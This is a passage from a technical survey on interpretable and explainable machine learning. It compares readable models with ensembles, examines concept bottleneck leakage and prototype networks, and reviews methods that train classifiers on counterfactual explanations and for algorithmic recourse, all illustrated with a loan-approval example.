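Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable models are less accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often kept over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) present the opposing view that more readable models tend to be less accurate, though they say simple models are competitive on simple problems.

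Krishnamoorthy's experiments quantify both using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. The table gives averages over 24 real datasets. LightGBM and XGBoost are large ensembles of trees, and RuleFit extracts a short set of rules from such an ensemble.

| Model | AUC | Parts a reader would have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 leaves |
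| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 rules and linear terms |

The EBM is almost exactly as accurate as the ensembles, but it has more than two thousand table cells, too many for anyone to read from start to finish. RuleFit's models are far shorter, but their AUC is about one percentage point lower.

In some applications, readable models score almost as well as the best alternatives. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430 and the best competitor, a pretrained neural network for tables called TabICL, scored 0.8440. TabICL took 1,154 seconds to process 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds.

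Larger benchmarks are less favourable to EBMs. In *TabArena* (2025), a tuned EBM has an Elo rating of 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM. A 400-point Elo gap means the stronger method should win ten times for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so with a 240-point lead, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. These wins can be narrow. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. If the best AUC were 0.900, the EBM's would be about 0.883 and LightGBM's about 0.891.

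Pretrained networks have since taken the lead. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets and places these networks at the top. The top-ranked method, Kumo-Tabular, has an average gap of only 4.4% to the best method on each dataset, so choosing an EBM probably now means giving up more predictive performance than before.

The simplest models sometimes fail badly. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. On three, logistic regression is within 0.04 of XGBoost. On another, logistic regression scores 0.36 and XGBoost 0.97, although a single decision tree reaches 0.93.

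Rudin is right that a trade-off isn't inevitable, and a bank that assumes one without trying a readable model is probably missing an opportunity. But her claim that there is often no significant difference now looks too strong for the average dataset. A typical loss of a percentage point or so of AUC may well be worth accepting for a loan decision that people have to contest. Under her reporting requirement, the bank's customers would at least see how large the loss is. The outright ban would depend on how close "as well" has to be, because a seller could claim an exemption over a difference of 0.001.

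### When a simple form is still hard to read

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies after preprocessing, so the complexity may have moved into the preprocessing. Suppose the bank's scoring system gives two points for a "stability index" above 0.7, and a program computes the index from three years of transactions. The scoring system has only a few terms, but "raise your stability index by 0.2" doesn't tell a person what to do. Mumuni and Mumuni note that even routine rescaling can change what an input means. To keep the explanation readable, the bank has to limit how it constructs features as well as how it combines them.

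Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If take-home pay is always 70% of salary, a weight of 2 on salary gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on salary and 1.43 on take-home pay. The formula still describes exactly what the model computes, but nobody can tell from the weights how much salary matters.

A model can also have too many parts. Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a reader can work through in full, such as short trees, from those whose parts she can only inspect one at a time, such as EBMs. Rudin replies that a large model can still give short explanations. A bank might refuse anyone who meets any one of hundreds of conditions, such as "a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts". It then only has to show each applicant one condition that she meets. This justifies the refusal but may not tell her how to reverse it, because she may meet two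 other conditions as well and would have to stop meeting all three.

Billa et al. and Krishnamoorthy counted the parts of models but did not test readers. These counts can mislead. Krishnamoorthy estimates that a typical RuleFit rule joins three or four conditions, so 133 rules may contain over 400 conditions. A model's form doesn't guarantee that an applicant can work out her own result. To find out whether people can, the bank has to give them the model and some sample cases and check their answers.

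### Decisions by way of named concepts

None of these forms suits images, because a weight on a single pixel means nothing to a person. A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have named, then decides using only those predictions. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks and improved when people corrected concepts it had predicted wrongly.

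Suppose the second stage classifies a knee as severely arthritic if 2 × spurs + 3 × narrowing is at least 3, where narrowing is of the joint space. If the first stage predicts 0.9 for spurs and 0.5 for narrowing from an X-ray, the total is 3.3 and the network reports severe arthritis. A doctor who sees no narrowing can set that concept to 0, which lowers the total to 1.8 and reverses the decision. This counterfactual is exact for the second stage, and a doctor can understand it far more easily than a change to thousands of pixels. But it doesn't show which features of the X-ray led the network to predict 0.5 for narrowing. It also holds spurs fixed, although the two may occur together in real knees.

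The counterfactual is informative only if each concept prediction means what its name suggests, and training doesn't ensure this. A network might predict 0.91 for "yellow wing" whenever it sees one species and 0.89 for another. Both predictions correctly indicate a yellow wing, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about the final decision from leaked information about other concepts.

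One symptom of leakage is accuracy higher than the true concepts allow, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the size of this excess. If the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is 80% and the network reaches 86%, the leakage is six percentage points. Correcting a concept can then make the decision worse. For example, changing the value for "yellow wing" from 0.91 to 1 corrects the concept but erases the information about the species hidden in the original value.

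*Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that if a network represents each image internally with d numbers, and a linear rule can separate the classes, then on the order of d randomly chosen "concepts" will keep the classes separable with high probability. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network with many concepts uses them as intended.

More flexible designs can make this worse. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, using concepts that a program had discovered. The first column shows how much more information a predicted concept carries about the decision than its true value does, and the second shows how much extra information predicted concepts carry about each other.

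| Design | About the decision | About other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Each concept is a list of numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Each concept is a probability distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The energy-based design looks best only because it predicts the decision from the image rather than from its concepts. When a network's decision does not depend on its concepts, encoding extra information in them cannot improve that decision. A low leakage score is therefore meaningless without also testing whether changing a concept changes the decision.

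The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as a hard bottleneck. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.89. The network can still pass a signal through a wrong concept value, but testing concept accuracy could detect this.

Other remedies restrict the connections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* specifies which concepts may influence each other and the decision, and reports that this reduces leakage. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the decision as a hierarchy in which each branching point has its own concepts. With m branching points, it would take on the order of m × d random concepts to keep the classes separable, so a hierarchy with ten points needs roughly ten times as many as a flat design. The hierarchy therefore makes it harder to separate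 classes using random concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that trained concepts are free of leakage.

Preventing all leakage can lower accuracy, because the named concepts may not contain all the information relevant to the decision. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unnamed concepts that carry the remaining information. This can reduce leakage through the named concepts, but a doctor who corrects one of them then controls only part of the decision. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, the hard bottleneck seems the better choice, with its loss of accuracy measured and reported.

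### Decisions by resemblance

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. In the bird classifier that Rudin describes, training selects typical parts for each species, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network finds the part of the new photograph most similar to each stored part, multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train.

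The weighted sum is the actual calculation, so anyone can check how much the throat contributed and whether the result would change without it. The similarities are harder to interpret. The network converts each image part into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Two throats may have similar lists because of their colour, their texture or the lighting, and the display doesn't show which. As with adversarial examples, two parts that look alike to a person may have very different lists. A designer can test this by changing one property at a time, such as the lighting, and checking whether the similarity changes even when the parts still look equally alike to a person.

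## Training a model on its own explanations

A bank that wants an explainable model doesn't have to restrict itself to a readable form. It can train an ordinary neural network and use the network's own explanations to correct it along the way. Most methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. The network makes a prediction for a training case.
2. A program computes an explanation of that prediction from the network's current weights.
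3. The program gives the explanation a number, which is low if the explanation has the property the bank wants.
4. The program adds this number to the training loss as a penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

Each adjustment changes the model, so the program has to keep computing new explanations. The number also has to change smoothly with the weights, which the recourse rate, for example, doesn't.

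### Penalties on gradients and logical rules

The simplest explanation to use is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed penalising the gradient for features that a person has marked irrelevant.

Suppose the bank buys a marketing index that has always equalled the applicant's income in past data. In a linear model, weights of 2 on income and 0 on the index give the same predictions on that data as weights of 1 and 1. The gradient for a feature is its weight, so a penalty on the squared weight of the index selects 2 and 0 without reducing accuracy on that data. If the seller later changes how it calculates the index, the model's predictions stay the same because it doesn't use the index.

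The penalty reduces accuracy if the marked feature contains information that the others lack. Suppose the best weight for accuracy is 1 and a weight of w adds (1 − w)² to the loss. With a penalty of λw², training settles at w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 9 and never reaches 0. A bank that considers a feature irrelevant for everyone should therefore delete it. The penalty is more useful when the irrelevant inputs differ from case to case, as background pixels do in photographs.

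A gradient only describes very small changes, so a model can satisfy the penalty and still use the marked feature. Suppose the bank's model adds 2 points for savings above $100. The gradient is zero for everyone who isn't exactly at $100, so the penalty is zero. But the refused applicant from the earlier examples, who scores −2, can get the loan by opening a savings account. A neural network can approximate such a step by being flat at the training cases and steep between them.

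Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) add logical rules to the loss after an explanation has revealed a fault. For example, if an explanation shows that the bank's network favours older applicants, the bank could add the rule "if the network approves someone at 50, it approves the same person at 30". To train the network on this rule, the bank has to measure how far the network breaks it. One common formula gives "if A then B" a truth value of 1 − a + b, with a maximum of 1, where a and b are the network's probabilities for A and B. If the network's probability of approval is 0.9 at 50 and 0.6 at 30, the rule has a truth value of 0.7 and the penalty is 0.3.

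The rule compares two complete predictions, so it can detect a sudden step that a gradient misses, as long as the two cases fall on opposite sides of the step. But it can only correct faults that somebody has noticed, and the explanation that revealed the fault has to be right.

### Naming a small set of sufficient inputs

A sufficient reason, the opposite of a counterfactual, is a set of features whose values are enough to keep the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output such a set with every prediction.

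They distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason, which differ in the values the remaining features may take. The table shows, for each kind, whether the refused applicant's debt of 2 is enough to explain her refusal under the original loan formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4.

| Kind | Values tried for income | Is a debt of 2 sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed value, such as 4.5 | Yes, the score is −1 |
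| Robust | Every value in a range around hers, such as 3.5 to 4.5 | Yes, the score is never above −1 |
| Probabilistic | Random values from people with the same debt | Yes, with 80% probability, if 80% of them earn less than 5 |

Shorter lists are easier to read, but finding the shortest one for a neural network is NP-hard for all three kinds. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is hard even to guarantee a list close to the shortest. In a dataset with 1,000 features, a list of all of them is always sufficient and at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest one. For the baseline and probabilistic kinds, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better ratio in the worst case unless P = NP.

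Their method, sufficient subset training, has the network learn to produce the list. Besides its prediction, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features above a threshold form the list. The program then runs the network a second time, keeping the listed features and replacing the rest. The loss is

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

Suppose the network outputs 0.3 for income and 0.9 for debt, and the threshold is 0.5. The list contains only debt, so the second run uses a debt of 2 and the baseline income of 4.5. If that run gives refusal a probability of 0.73, the faithfulness loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. The size loss is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Without the size loss, the network could always give a faithful explanation by listing every feature.

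The second run also addresses a weakness of post hoc methods, which test lists on inputs such as a photograph with most of its pixels replaced. An ordinary network isn't trained on such inputs, so its predictions for them may be meaningless. Sufficient subset training includes them in the training data. Bassan and colleagues report that, on image and language classification tasks, their networks produced short, faithful lists much faster than post hoc methods did and were about as accurate as ordinary networks. In an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the post hoc method Anchors returned a larger set of pixels than the trained network did, and another, SIS, returned a set that wasn't sufficient.

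However, all three losses could be low even when the explanation is worthless, because the same network chooses the list and makes the second prediction. It could keep one pixel in the top corner for every cat and one in the bottom corner for every dog, then identify the animal from the pixel's position. This resembles the leakage in concept bottleneck networks. A tester could check for it by giving the listed pixels to a separately trained network or to a person.

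### One network for the decision and the counterfactual

*CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021) trains a single network to produce both a prediction and a counterfactual. An encoder compresses the applicant's details into a short list of numbers. A predictor turns this list into a probability of approval. A generator takes the same list, along with the predictor's last internal values, and outputs a changed version of the applicant's details as the counterfactual. During training, this counterfactual goes back through the encoder and the predictor to check whether the decision has changed.

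Write p for the predicted probability of approval for the real applicant x, p′ for that of the counterfactual x′, and y for the true outcome, which is 1 or 0. The loss for one case is

(y − p)² + 0.2 × (p − (1 − p′))² + 0.01 × (x − x′)²

The three terms reward accuracy, validity and closeness. The validity term is smallest when p′ is 0.8 if p is 0.2, and when p′ is 0.95 if p is 0.05. So the loss favours a confident approval for people whom the network confidently refuses, although a p′ just over 0.5 would be enough for approval. This probably makes these people's counterfactuals more demanding than necessary.

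The first two terms conflict. For a refused applicant who would have defaulted, the first term rewards a low probability at x, while the second rewards a high probability at x′, which should be close to x. Guo and colleagues prove that the two gradients point in opposing directions when x and x′ are nearly identical, so they update the weights twice for each batch of cases, first for accuracy and then for the other two terms.

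The next table compares CounterNet with Wachter's gradient search, which explained a separate network trained only for accuracy. Distance is the sum of absolute changes in rescaled features.

| Dataset | Validity, search | Validity, CounterNet | Distance, search | Distance, CounterNet | Time, search | Time, CounterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 76% | 99.5% | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1,432 ms | 0.6 ms |
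| HELOC (home credit) | 100% | 99% | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1,340 ms | 0.4 ms |
| OULAD (online students) | 100% | 99.5% | 12.8 | 11.9 | 1,706 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Student grades | 80% | 99% | 13.2 | 20.1 | 1,929 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Titanic survival | 91% | 100% | 16.5 | 14.7 | 2,146 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 986 ms | 0.3 ms |

CounterNet is between 1,500 and 3,600 times faster, and its accuracy differs from that of the separate network by about half a percentage point on average. A lender that explains one refusal at a time would hardly notice the difference between a millisecond and a second and a half. The speed comes from using a generator, not from training it together with the predictor. One post hoc generator took 1.7 milliseconds on the income data, though only 66% of its counterfactuals were valid. Another, which retries until it succeeds, produced only valid counterfactuals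 on five of the six datasets and took 3 to 6 milliseconds on those. CounterNet's advantage over that generator is that its counterfactuals required less change on all five.

A valid counterfactual may not be sensible advice. Guo and colleagues illustrate CounterNet with a person in the income data who finished high school and works 48 hours a week. CounterNet suggests that he get a doctorate and cut his hours to 33.5 to be classified as earning more than $50,000. They acknowledge that CounterNet doesn't consider causes or how hard a change is to make.

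*VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) is designed to make the counterfactuals more realistic. Its network also has shared layers and a predictor, but the generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. This works like the autoencoder in REVISE, except that the encoder and decoder also receive the predicted probability of each class. The latent code then doesn't have to record the class, so it can describe everything else about the person.

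During training, VCNet's autoencoder only learns to reproduce real cases. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the prediction error, and a term that keeps the latent codes close to a standard normal distribution. Because training involves no counterfactuals, VCNet avoids CounterNet's conflict and needs only one update per batch. To explain a refusal, VCNet keeps the applicant's latent code but sets the decoder's class input to "approved".

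Suppose the decoder has learned these two patterns, where z is the code:

| Class | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3.5 + z | 2.25 − 0.5z |
| Approved | 6 + z | 1.75 − 0.5z |

The applicant with income 4 and debt 2 has z = 0.5. Switching the class gives an income of 6.5 and a debt of 1.5. This counterfactual is slightly better off than the typical approved customer, just as she was slightly better off than the typical refused one. But the changes add up to 3, although paying off 0.67 of debt would have been enough for approval.

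The experiments show the same pattern. Guyomard and colleagues measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real case with the same prediction, as a share of the average distance between such cases. On the income data this was 0.04 for VCNet and 0.31 for CounterNet. VCNet did better on all six datasets, but its counterfactuals required larger changes on five of them. The measure uses the network's predictions to choose the real cases, so a counterfactual can score well by resembling a case the network misclassified.

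They also tested what joint training adds, by first training the predictor alone and then fitting the same kind of autoencoder to it.

| Dataset | Validity, trained together | Validity, trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 100% | 84% |
| OULAD (online students) | 100% | 74% |
| HELOC (home credit) | 100% | 77% |
| Student grades | 96% | 46% |
| Titanic survival | 92% | 38% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 59% |

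Accuracy was about the same either way. This comparison is better evidence for joint training than the one between CounterNet and older methods, because the generator has the same design in both columns. It doesn't show whether joint training improved the generator or made the predictor more likely to accept the generator's output.

Neither network guarantees a valid counterfactual, so a bank should check each one with the predictor and search for another if it is invalid. Unlike a prototype network, neither uses its explanation to reach its decision.

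### Counterfactual training

*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, leaves the network's design alone. A gradient search computes counterfactuals for the current model during training, and the objective uses them to change the model. The method works for any classifier with gradients, but the bank still has to run a search for each refused applicant afterwards. The objective has four terms:

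minimise classification loss + λ₁ × contrast + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × energy size

The first is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions. The contrast term uses the classifier's energy, which, as in ECCCo, is the negative of its raw score for a class. It compares the energies of two cases for the same desired class:

contrast = energy of a real case − energy of a counterfactual

Suppose the network gives a real approved customer a raw approval score of 3 and the refused applicant's counterfactual a 5. The contrast is −3 − (−5) = 2. The network has scored an artificial profile as more typical of approved customers than a real one, so training reduces the contrast by raising the real customer's score and lowering the counterfactual's. Once the counterfactuals resemble real cases, the two effects roughly cancel out.

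This comparison includes only mature counterfactuals. A counterfactual is mature if the model's probability for the desired class reaches a set threshold (0.5 for most datasets) within a fixed number of search steps.

The adversarial term reuses points from earlier in the search. In the gradient search on the loan model, the first step led to income 4.16 and debt 1.76, and the second to income 4.23 and debt 1.65. If the bank considers changes of up to 0.3 per feature too small to matter, the first point is within the limit and the second isn't, because debt has fallen by 0.35. Training adds the last point within the limit, here the first, as an extra case with the applicant's original label. This trains the network not to change its decision over trivial differences, and it adds little computation because the search has already found the point.

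The last term is the sum of the squared energies in the contrast, which is 9 + 25 = 34 in the example. Without this term, the network could keep reducing the contrast by making its scores more and more extreme.

In each round of training, the program draws a sample of cases, gives each a random target class, and picks a real case from that class for comparison. It then runs all the searches, spreads the results across the batches of ordinary training data, and updates the weights using the full objective.

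### Features that people cannot change

The contrast term can inadvertently penalize applicants for features the search can't change, such as age. Suppose the refused applicant is 25 and the program compares her counterfactual, which must also be 25, with a real approved customer of 50. Raising the real customer's score relative to the counterfactual's then trains the network to associate being older with approval, which makes things worse for her.

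Counterfactual training avoids this by pretending that the real customer has the applicant's age. For a linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. The gradient of the contrast with respect to the weight on a feature, in the score for the desired class, is

value in the counterfactual − value in the real case

In units of ten years, this is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 for age, so a training step with a rate of 0.01 raises the weight on age by 0.025. With age protected, the difference is 0 and the contrast does not change that weight. The weights on income and debt still change, so the network should come to rely relatively more on features she can change. For features that can change in only one direction, the program makes the same substitution whenever the real case lies in the impossible direction.

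*Counterfactual Training* includes a proposition that protection lowers a classifier's sensitivity to a feature, relative to the other features, under these conditions:

- The classifier is linear and converts its scores into probabilities in the standard way, with a softmax function.
- Within each class, the features follow normal distributions, are independent of each other, and have the same spread as in the other classes.
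- At least one other feature can change and helps to tell the classes apart.

The proof shows which way the contrast term tends to push the weights at the start of training. It compares protecting the feature with applying the contrast term to that feature too, not with ordinary training. It doesn't show that the sensitivity falls to zero. Independence is a strong assumption for loans, since income, savings and years of employment all tend to rise with age.

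These relationships also limit what protection can achieve. If the bank protects age but not years of employment, the network can use years of employment as a proxy for age. The method's developers acknowledge this problem and add that the bank could make things harder for some people by shifting the network's reliance to features such as education, which disadvantaged groups may find more difficult to change.

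### Results on nine datasets

The developers compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on small networks with one hidden layer, using ECCCo to produce the counterfactuals in both training and testing. The table shows how counterfactual training changed implausibility, cost and validity. Implausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to all real cases in the desired class. For cost and validity, the search could not change protected features, which were age in the real tabular data, the first feature in the artificial data, and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digit images.

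| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Validity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial) | −59% | −43% | 48% → 71% |
| Separable clusters (artificial) | −26% | −16% | 100% → 100% |
| Moons (artificial) | −20% | −5% | 98% → 100% |
| Overlapping clusters (artificial) | +2%* | −41% | 56% → 34% |
| Adult (income) | 0%* | −4%* | 99% → 70% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
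| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 97% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |
| Average | −16% | −18% | 89% → 83% |

*Not a statistically significant change.

Plausibility improved by about 10% on three of the four real tables and not at all on the fourth, far less than on the circles. A 10% reduction in the score is hard to interpret, because even a real customer is some distance from the average customer and could never score zero. A second measure, which is zero only if the counterfactuals and the real cases have the same distribution, fell by 25% to 63% on the real tables. On the digits, its margin of error was too large to support any conclusion.

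A more serious problem is that implausibility and cost are averaged over only the valid counterfactuals. Suppose four people have counterfactuals that cost 1, 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2. If the search fails for the fourth person under a new model and the other three costs stay the same, the average drops to 1, although nobody is better off. On the income data, the search's failure rate rose from 1% to 30%. On the credit card data, it rose from zero to 26%, and the average cost of the remaining counterfactuals still went up. Excluding failed searches can hardly explain the lower costs on California housing and Give Me Some Credit, where the search nearly always succeeded.

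When no features were protected, average validity fell from 94% to 91% after counterfactual training. Validity rose from 51% to 100% on the circles dataset, but its average across the other eight datasets fell from 99.6% to 90%. Average cost rose by just under 2%.

The developers argue that lower validity isn't a shortcoming, because counterfactual training removes nearby but implausible counterfactuals. The search then has to go further, and they say it would succeed more often with more than the 50 steps it had in the test. They may be right, but a longer search would have settled the question. These networks have only 32 hidden units, so an exact solver might have shown which people had no counterfactual. An applicant whose search fails gets no explanation, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that she has recourse.

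The higher cost on the digits is easier to defend. The ordinary network's cheapest counterfactuals are adversarial examples, so losing them is an improvement.

The most worrying result came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting financial distress. Counterfactuals that leave age alone needed 66% smaller changes to the input after training. This was the largest reduction on any dataset, and it suggests that the network had come to rely less on age. But a direct measure of sensitivity to age, which adds up gradients along a path from a random reference input to the real case, rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Accuracy on unaltered data also fell substantially, which it did on no other dataset. The developers suggest that the data may violate the proposition's assumptions, that other parts of the objective may outweigh the protection, or that the reference input may be unsuitable. On the credit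 card data, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but counterfactuals needed larger changes. The size of the change a counterfactual needs is evidently a poor guide to whether a model relies on a protected feature.

To find out which parts of the objective matter, the developers trained some networks without the adversarial term and others without the contrast. Each term by itself improved both plausibility and resistance to adversarial attacks. The contrast accounted for most of the gain in plausibility, though adding the adversarial term helped on the income data and the digits. On the two credit datasets, the full objective produced the most robust networks but did not improve plausibility over a partial objective. A bank that mainly wants plausible counterfactuals from its credit model might therefore do about as well with a simpler method.

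The results also depend on how the program computes counterfactuals during training. ECCCo generally worked best. REVISE gave smaller improvements and sometimes made plausibility worse, probably because its counterfactuals are less faithful to the classifier. Longer searches and more counterfactuals per round helped, but they take more computing time. Training one larger network on the digits took 30 to 45 minutes, versus about 15 for ordinary training. The method is also sensitive to the weight on the energies, so a bank would have to train many networks to find good settings. The bank can save some time by training normally for the first half and using counterfactuals only in the second. This shortcut still brought improvements.

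### A better model or a better score

Training on any measure of explanation quality can improve the measure without improving the model. For example, a network can have zero gradients for a feature it uses, or identify an animal from the position of a single pixel. CounterNet's second update can make a counterfactual valid either by moving it or by changing the predictor until it classifies the profile as approved. The accuracy term does little to prevent that change to the predictor if no real customer resembles the profile. Counterfactual training adjusts the classifier's energies so that an energy-based search ends near real cases, and the test then uses the same kind of search.

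In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) warns that focusing narrowly on plausibility can mislead people into trusting untrustworthy systems. Altmeyer, who helped develop counterfactual training, recommends faithful explanations as the remedy because they expose a model's faults, which training can then correct. This is a good reason to train with ECCCo rather than REVISE, though checking the result with a method that training didn't use is still worthwhile.

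The most convincing test would be to plant a known fault in the data. Suppose people who applied through the bank's app used to repay more often, only because the bank first offered the app to its best customers. A network trained on those records will learn to favour app users. The bank marks app use as irrelevant, trains the network on its own explanations, and tests it on new customers whose app use is unrelated to repayment.

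| Network | Explanation score | Accuracy on past customers | Accuracy on new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Poor | 85% | 70% |
| Explanation training that corrects the fault | Good | 84% | 82% |
| Explanation training that hides the fault | Good | 85% | 70% |

The bank can tell the last two networks apart by their accuracy on new customers but not by their explanation score. It could also switch the recorded channel from "app" to "branch" in each test case and count how many decisions change, which would reveal a sudden step in a network's output that gradients miss.

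To evaluate counterfactuals, the bank needs a model that was not used in training. Garg and colleagues used a hidden random forest to supply the "true" outcomes, and the same approach could show whether a model other than their own predictor would also classify CounterNet's or VCNet's counterfactuals as good risks. The bank should also run an exact search where it can and include every refused person in the averages, counting failed searches as failures.

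The best existing evidence that counterfactual training changes more than the score it optimizes comes from adversarial attacks. In some cases, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell almost to zero under attack, while networks trained on counterfactuals largely kept their accuracy. The adversarial term trains for this robustness directly, which accounts for part of the result, but networks trained with only the contrast term also became substantially more robust. Accuracy under attack shows that a network no longer reverses its decisions over tiny changes, but it doesn't measure explanations. A network can pass that test and still rely on age, so a bank concerned about this has to test for it directly.

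## Training a model so that people can reverse its decisions

Training on counterfactuals can change what a model relies on, but it doesn't ensure that a refused person can reverse the decision. A better search doesn't ensure this either, because it can only find changes that the trained model already accepts. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trained XGBoost and LightGBM ensembles on six public datasets, then searched for changes within a set budget that would get refused people accepted. The search found such a change for 9% to 73% of them, depending on the dataset and the budget. On FICO, a set of home credit records, XGBoost was 72.8% accurate and left 9% of refused people with recourse. Hossain and colleagues also trained a model to allow recourse, which was 71.9% accurate and left 91% of refused people with recourse.

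Whether a change is within an applicant's reach depends on how the bank adds up effort. The applicant with income 4 and debt 2, both in units of $10,000, scores −2 under the loan formula (2 × income − 3 × debt − 4), so the bank refuses her. Suppose the limit on her changes is 0.5, or $5,000. If that limit applies to each feature separately, she can earn $5,000 more and also owe $5,000 less. She gains 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points and the bank approves her. If the limit applies to the total, her best option is to reduce her debt by $5,000, which gains 1.5 points and leaves her at −0.5, so the bank still refuses her. The training methods below differ in which kind of limit they can handle.

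### Proving that a person has no recourse

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) distinguish finding a change that would reverse a person's decision from proving that no such change exists, which they call recourse verification. Ustun and colleagues' integer program can prove this for linear models, but most search methods can't, and some recommend impossible changes, such as lengthening a person's account history by years without also raising their age.

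Kothari and colleagues' method lists every profile a person can reach, called the reachable set. A solver finds the smallest allowed change, and the program records the resulting profile and excludes that change. This repeats until no allowed change remains. The program then runs the model on each profile. If the loan applicant can change income and debt in steps of $1,000, with a total limit of $5,000, her reachable set has 21 profiles, including her present one. The best scores −0.5, so she has no recourse. With a limit of $5,000 on each feature instead, the set has 36 profiles, and the bank would approve five.

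The set of reachable profiles depends on the person and the rules but not on the model, so the bank can reuse it after retraining and with any model it can query. But the set can be very large. Ten features with six reachable values each give about 60 million profiles, and a continuous feature has to be cut into steps first. A partial list is enough to prove that someone has recourse, but not that she has none.

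Kothari and colleagues use a small example to show how accuracy and recourse can conflict. A lender knows whether each of 150 past applicants had applied before and whether they were 60 or older.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Defaulted | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

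Nobody can become younger or undo an earlier application, so the 42 people in the last row can't reach any other row. Fifteen of them would have repaid and 27 would not. With only these two features, the lender must either approve all 42 or leave them all without recourse. Approving them lowers accuracy from 68% to 60%. No training method can avoid that choice, but the lender could collect another feature that people can change and that separates the two groups, such as current debt.

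A bank can run this audit using only the rules that apply to everyone, such as the fact that age never decreases. If someone has no recourse under those rules, that finding holds whatever her personal circumstances. Someone who does have recourse under them may still be unable to use it because of her circumstances, so Kothari and colleagues recommend the audit for flagging harmful models, not for certifying safe ones. They also note that some systems should fail the audit, such as a filter for abusive posts, which should not give a banned user an easy way through.

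### Adding the best affordable change to the loss

Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, adapted a technique that engineers use against adversarial examples. In adversarial training, a program looks for the small change to each input that damages the model's prediction most, then trains the model to resist it. Ross and colleagues look for the permitted change that helps the person most, then train the model to accept it:

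minimise average of [ loss(x, y) + λ × min over δ of loss(x + δ, approved) ]

Here y is the true outcome and δ is any change within the limits. For the loan applicant with a limit of 0.5 on each feature, the best δ raises her score to 0.5. With the usual logistic loss, the second term is then log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.47. If the limit applies to the total, her best score is −0.5 and the term is 0.97. Training adjusts the weights more in the second case because she is still short of approval.

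Finding the best δ for every case at every training step would be slow, so the program uses the slope of the loss to set up and solve a small linear problem instead. The result is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a neural network, where the method can miss recourse that exists. On the COMPAS data, it found recourse for none of the people an ordinary network turned down, while a full gradient search found it for 58%.

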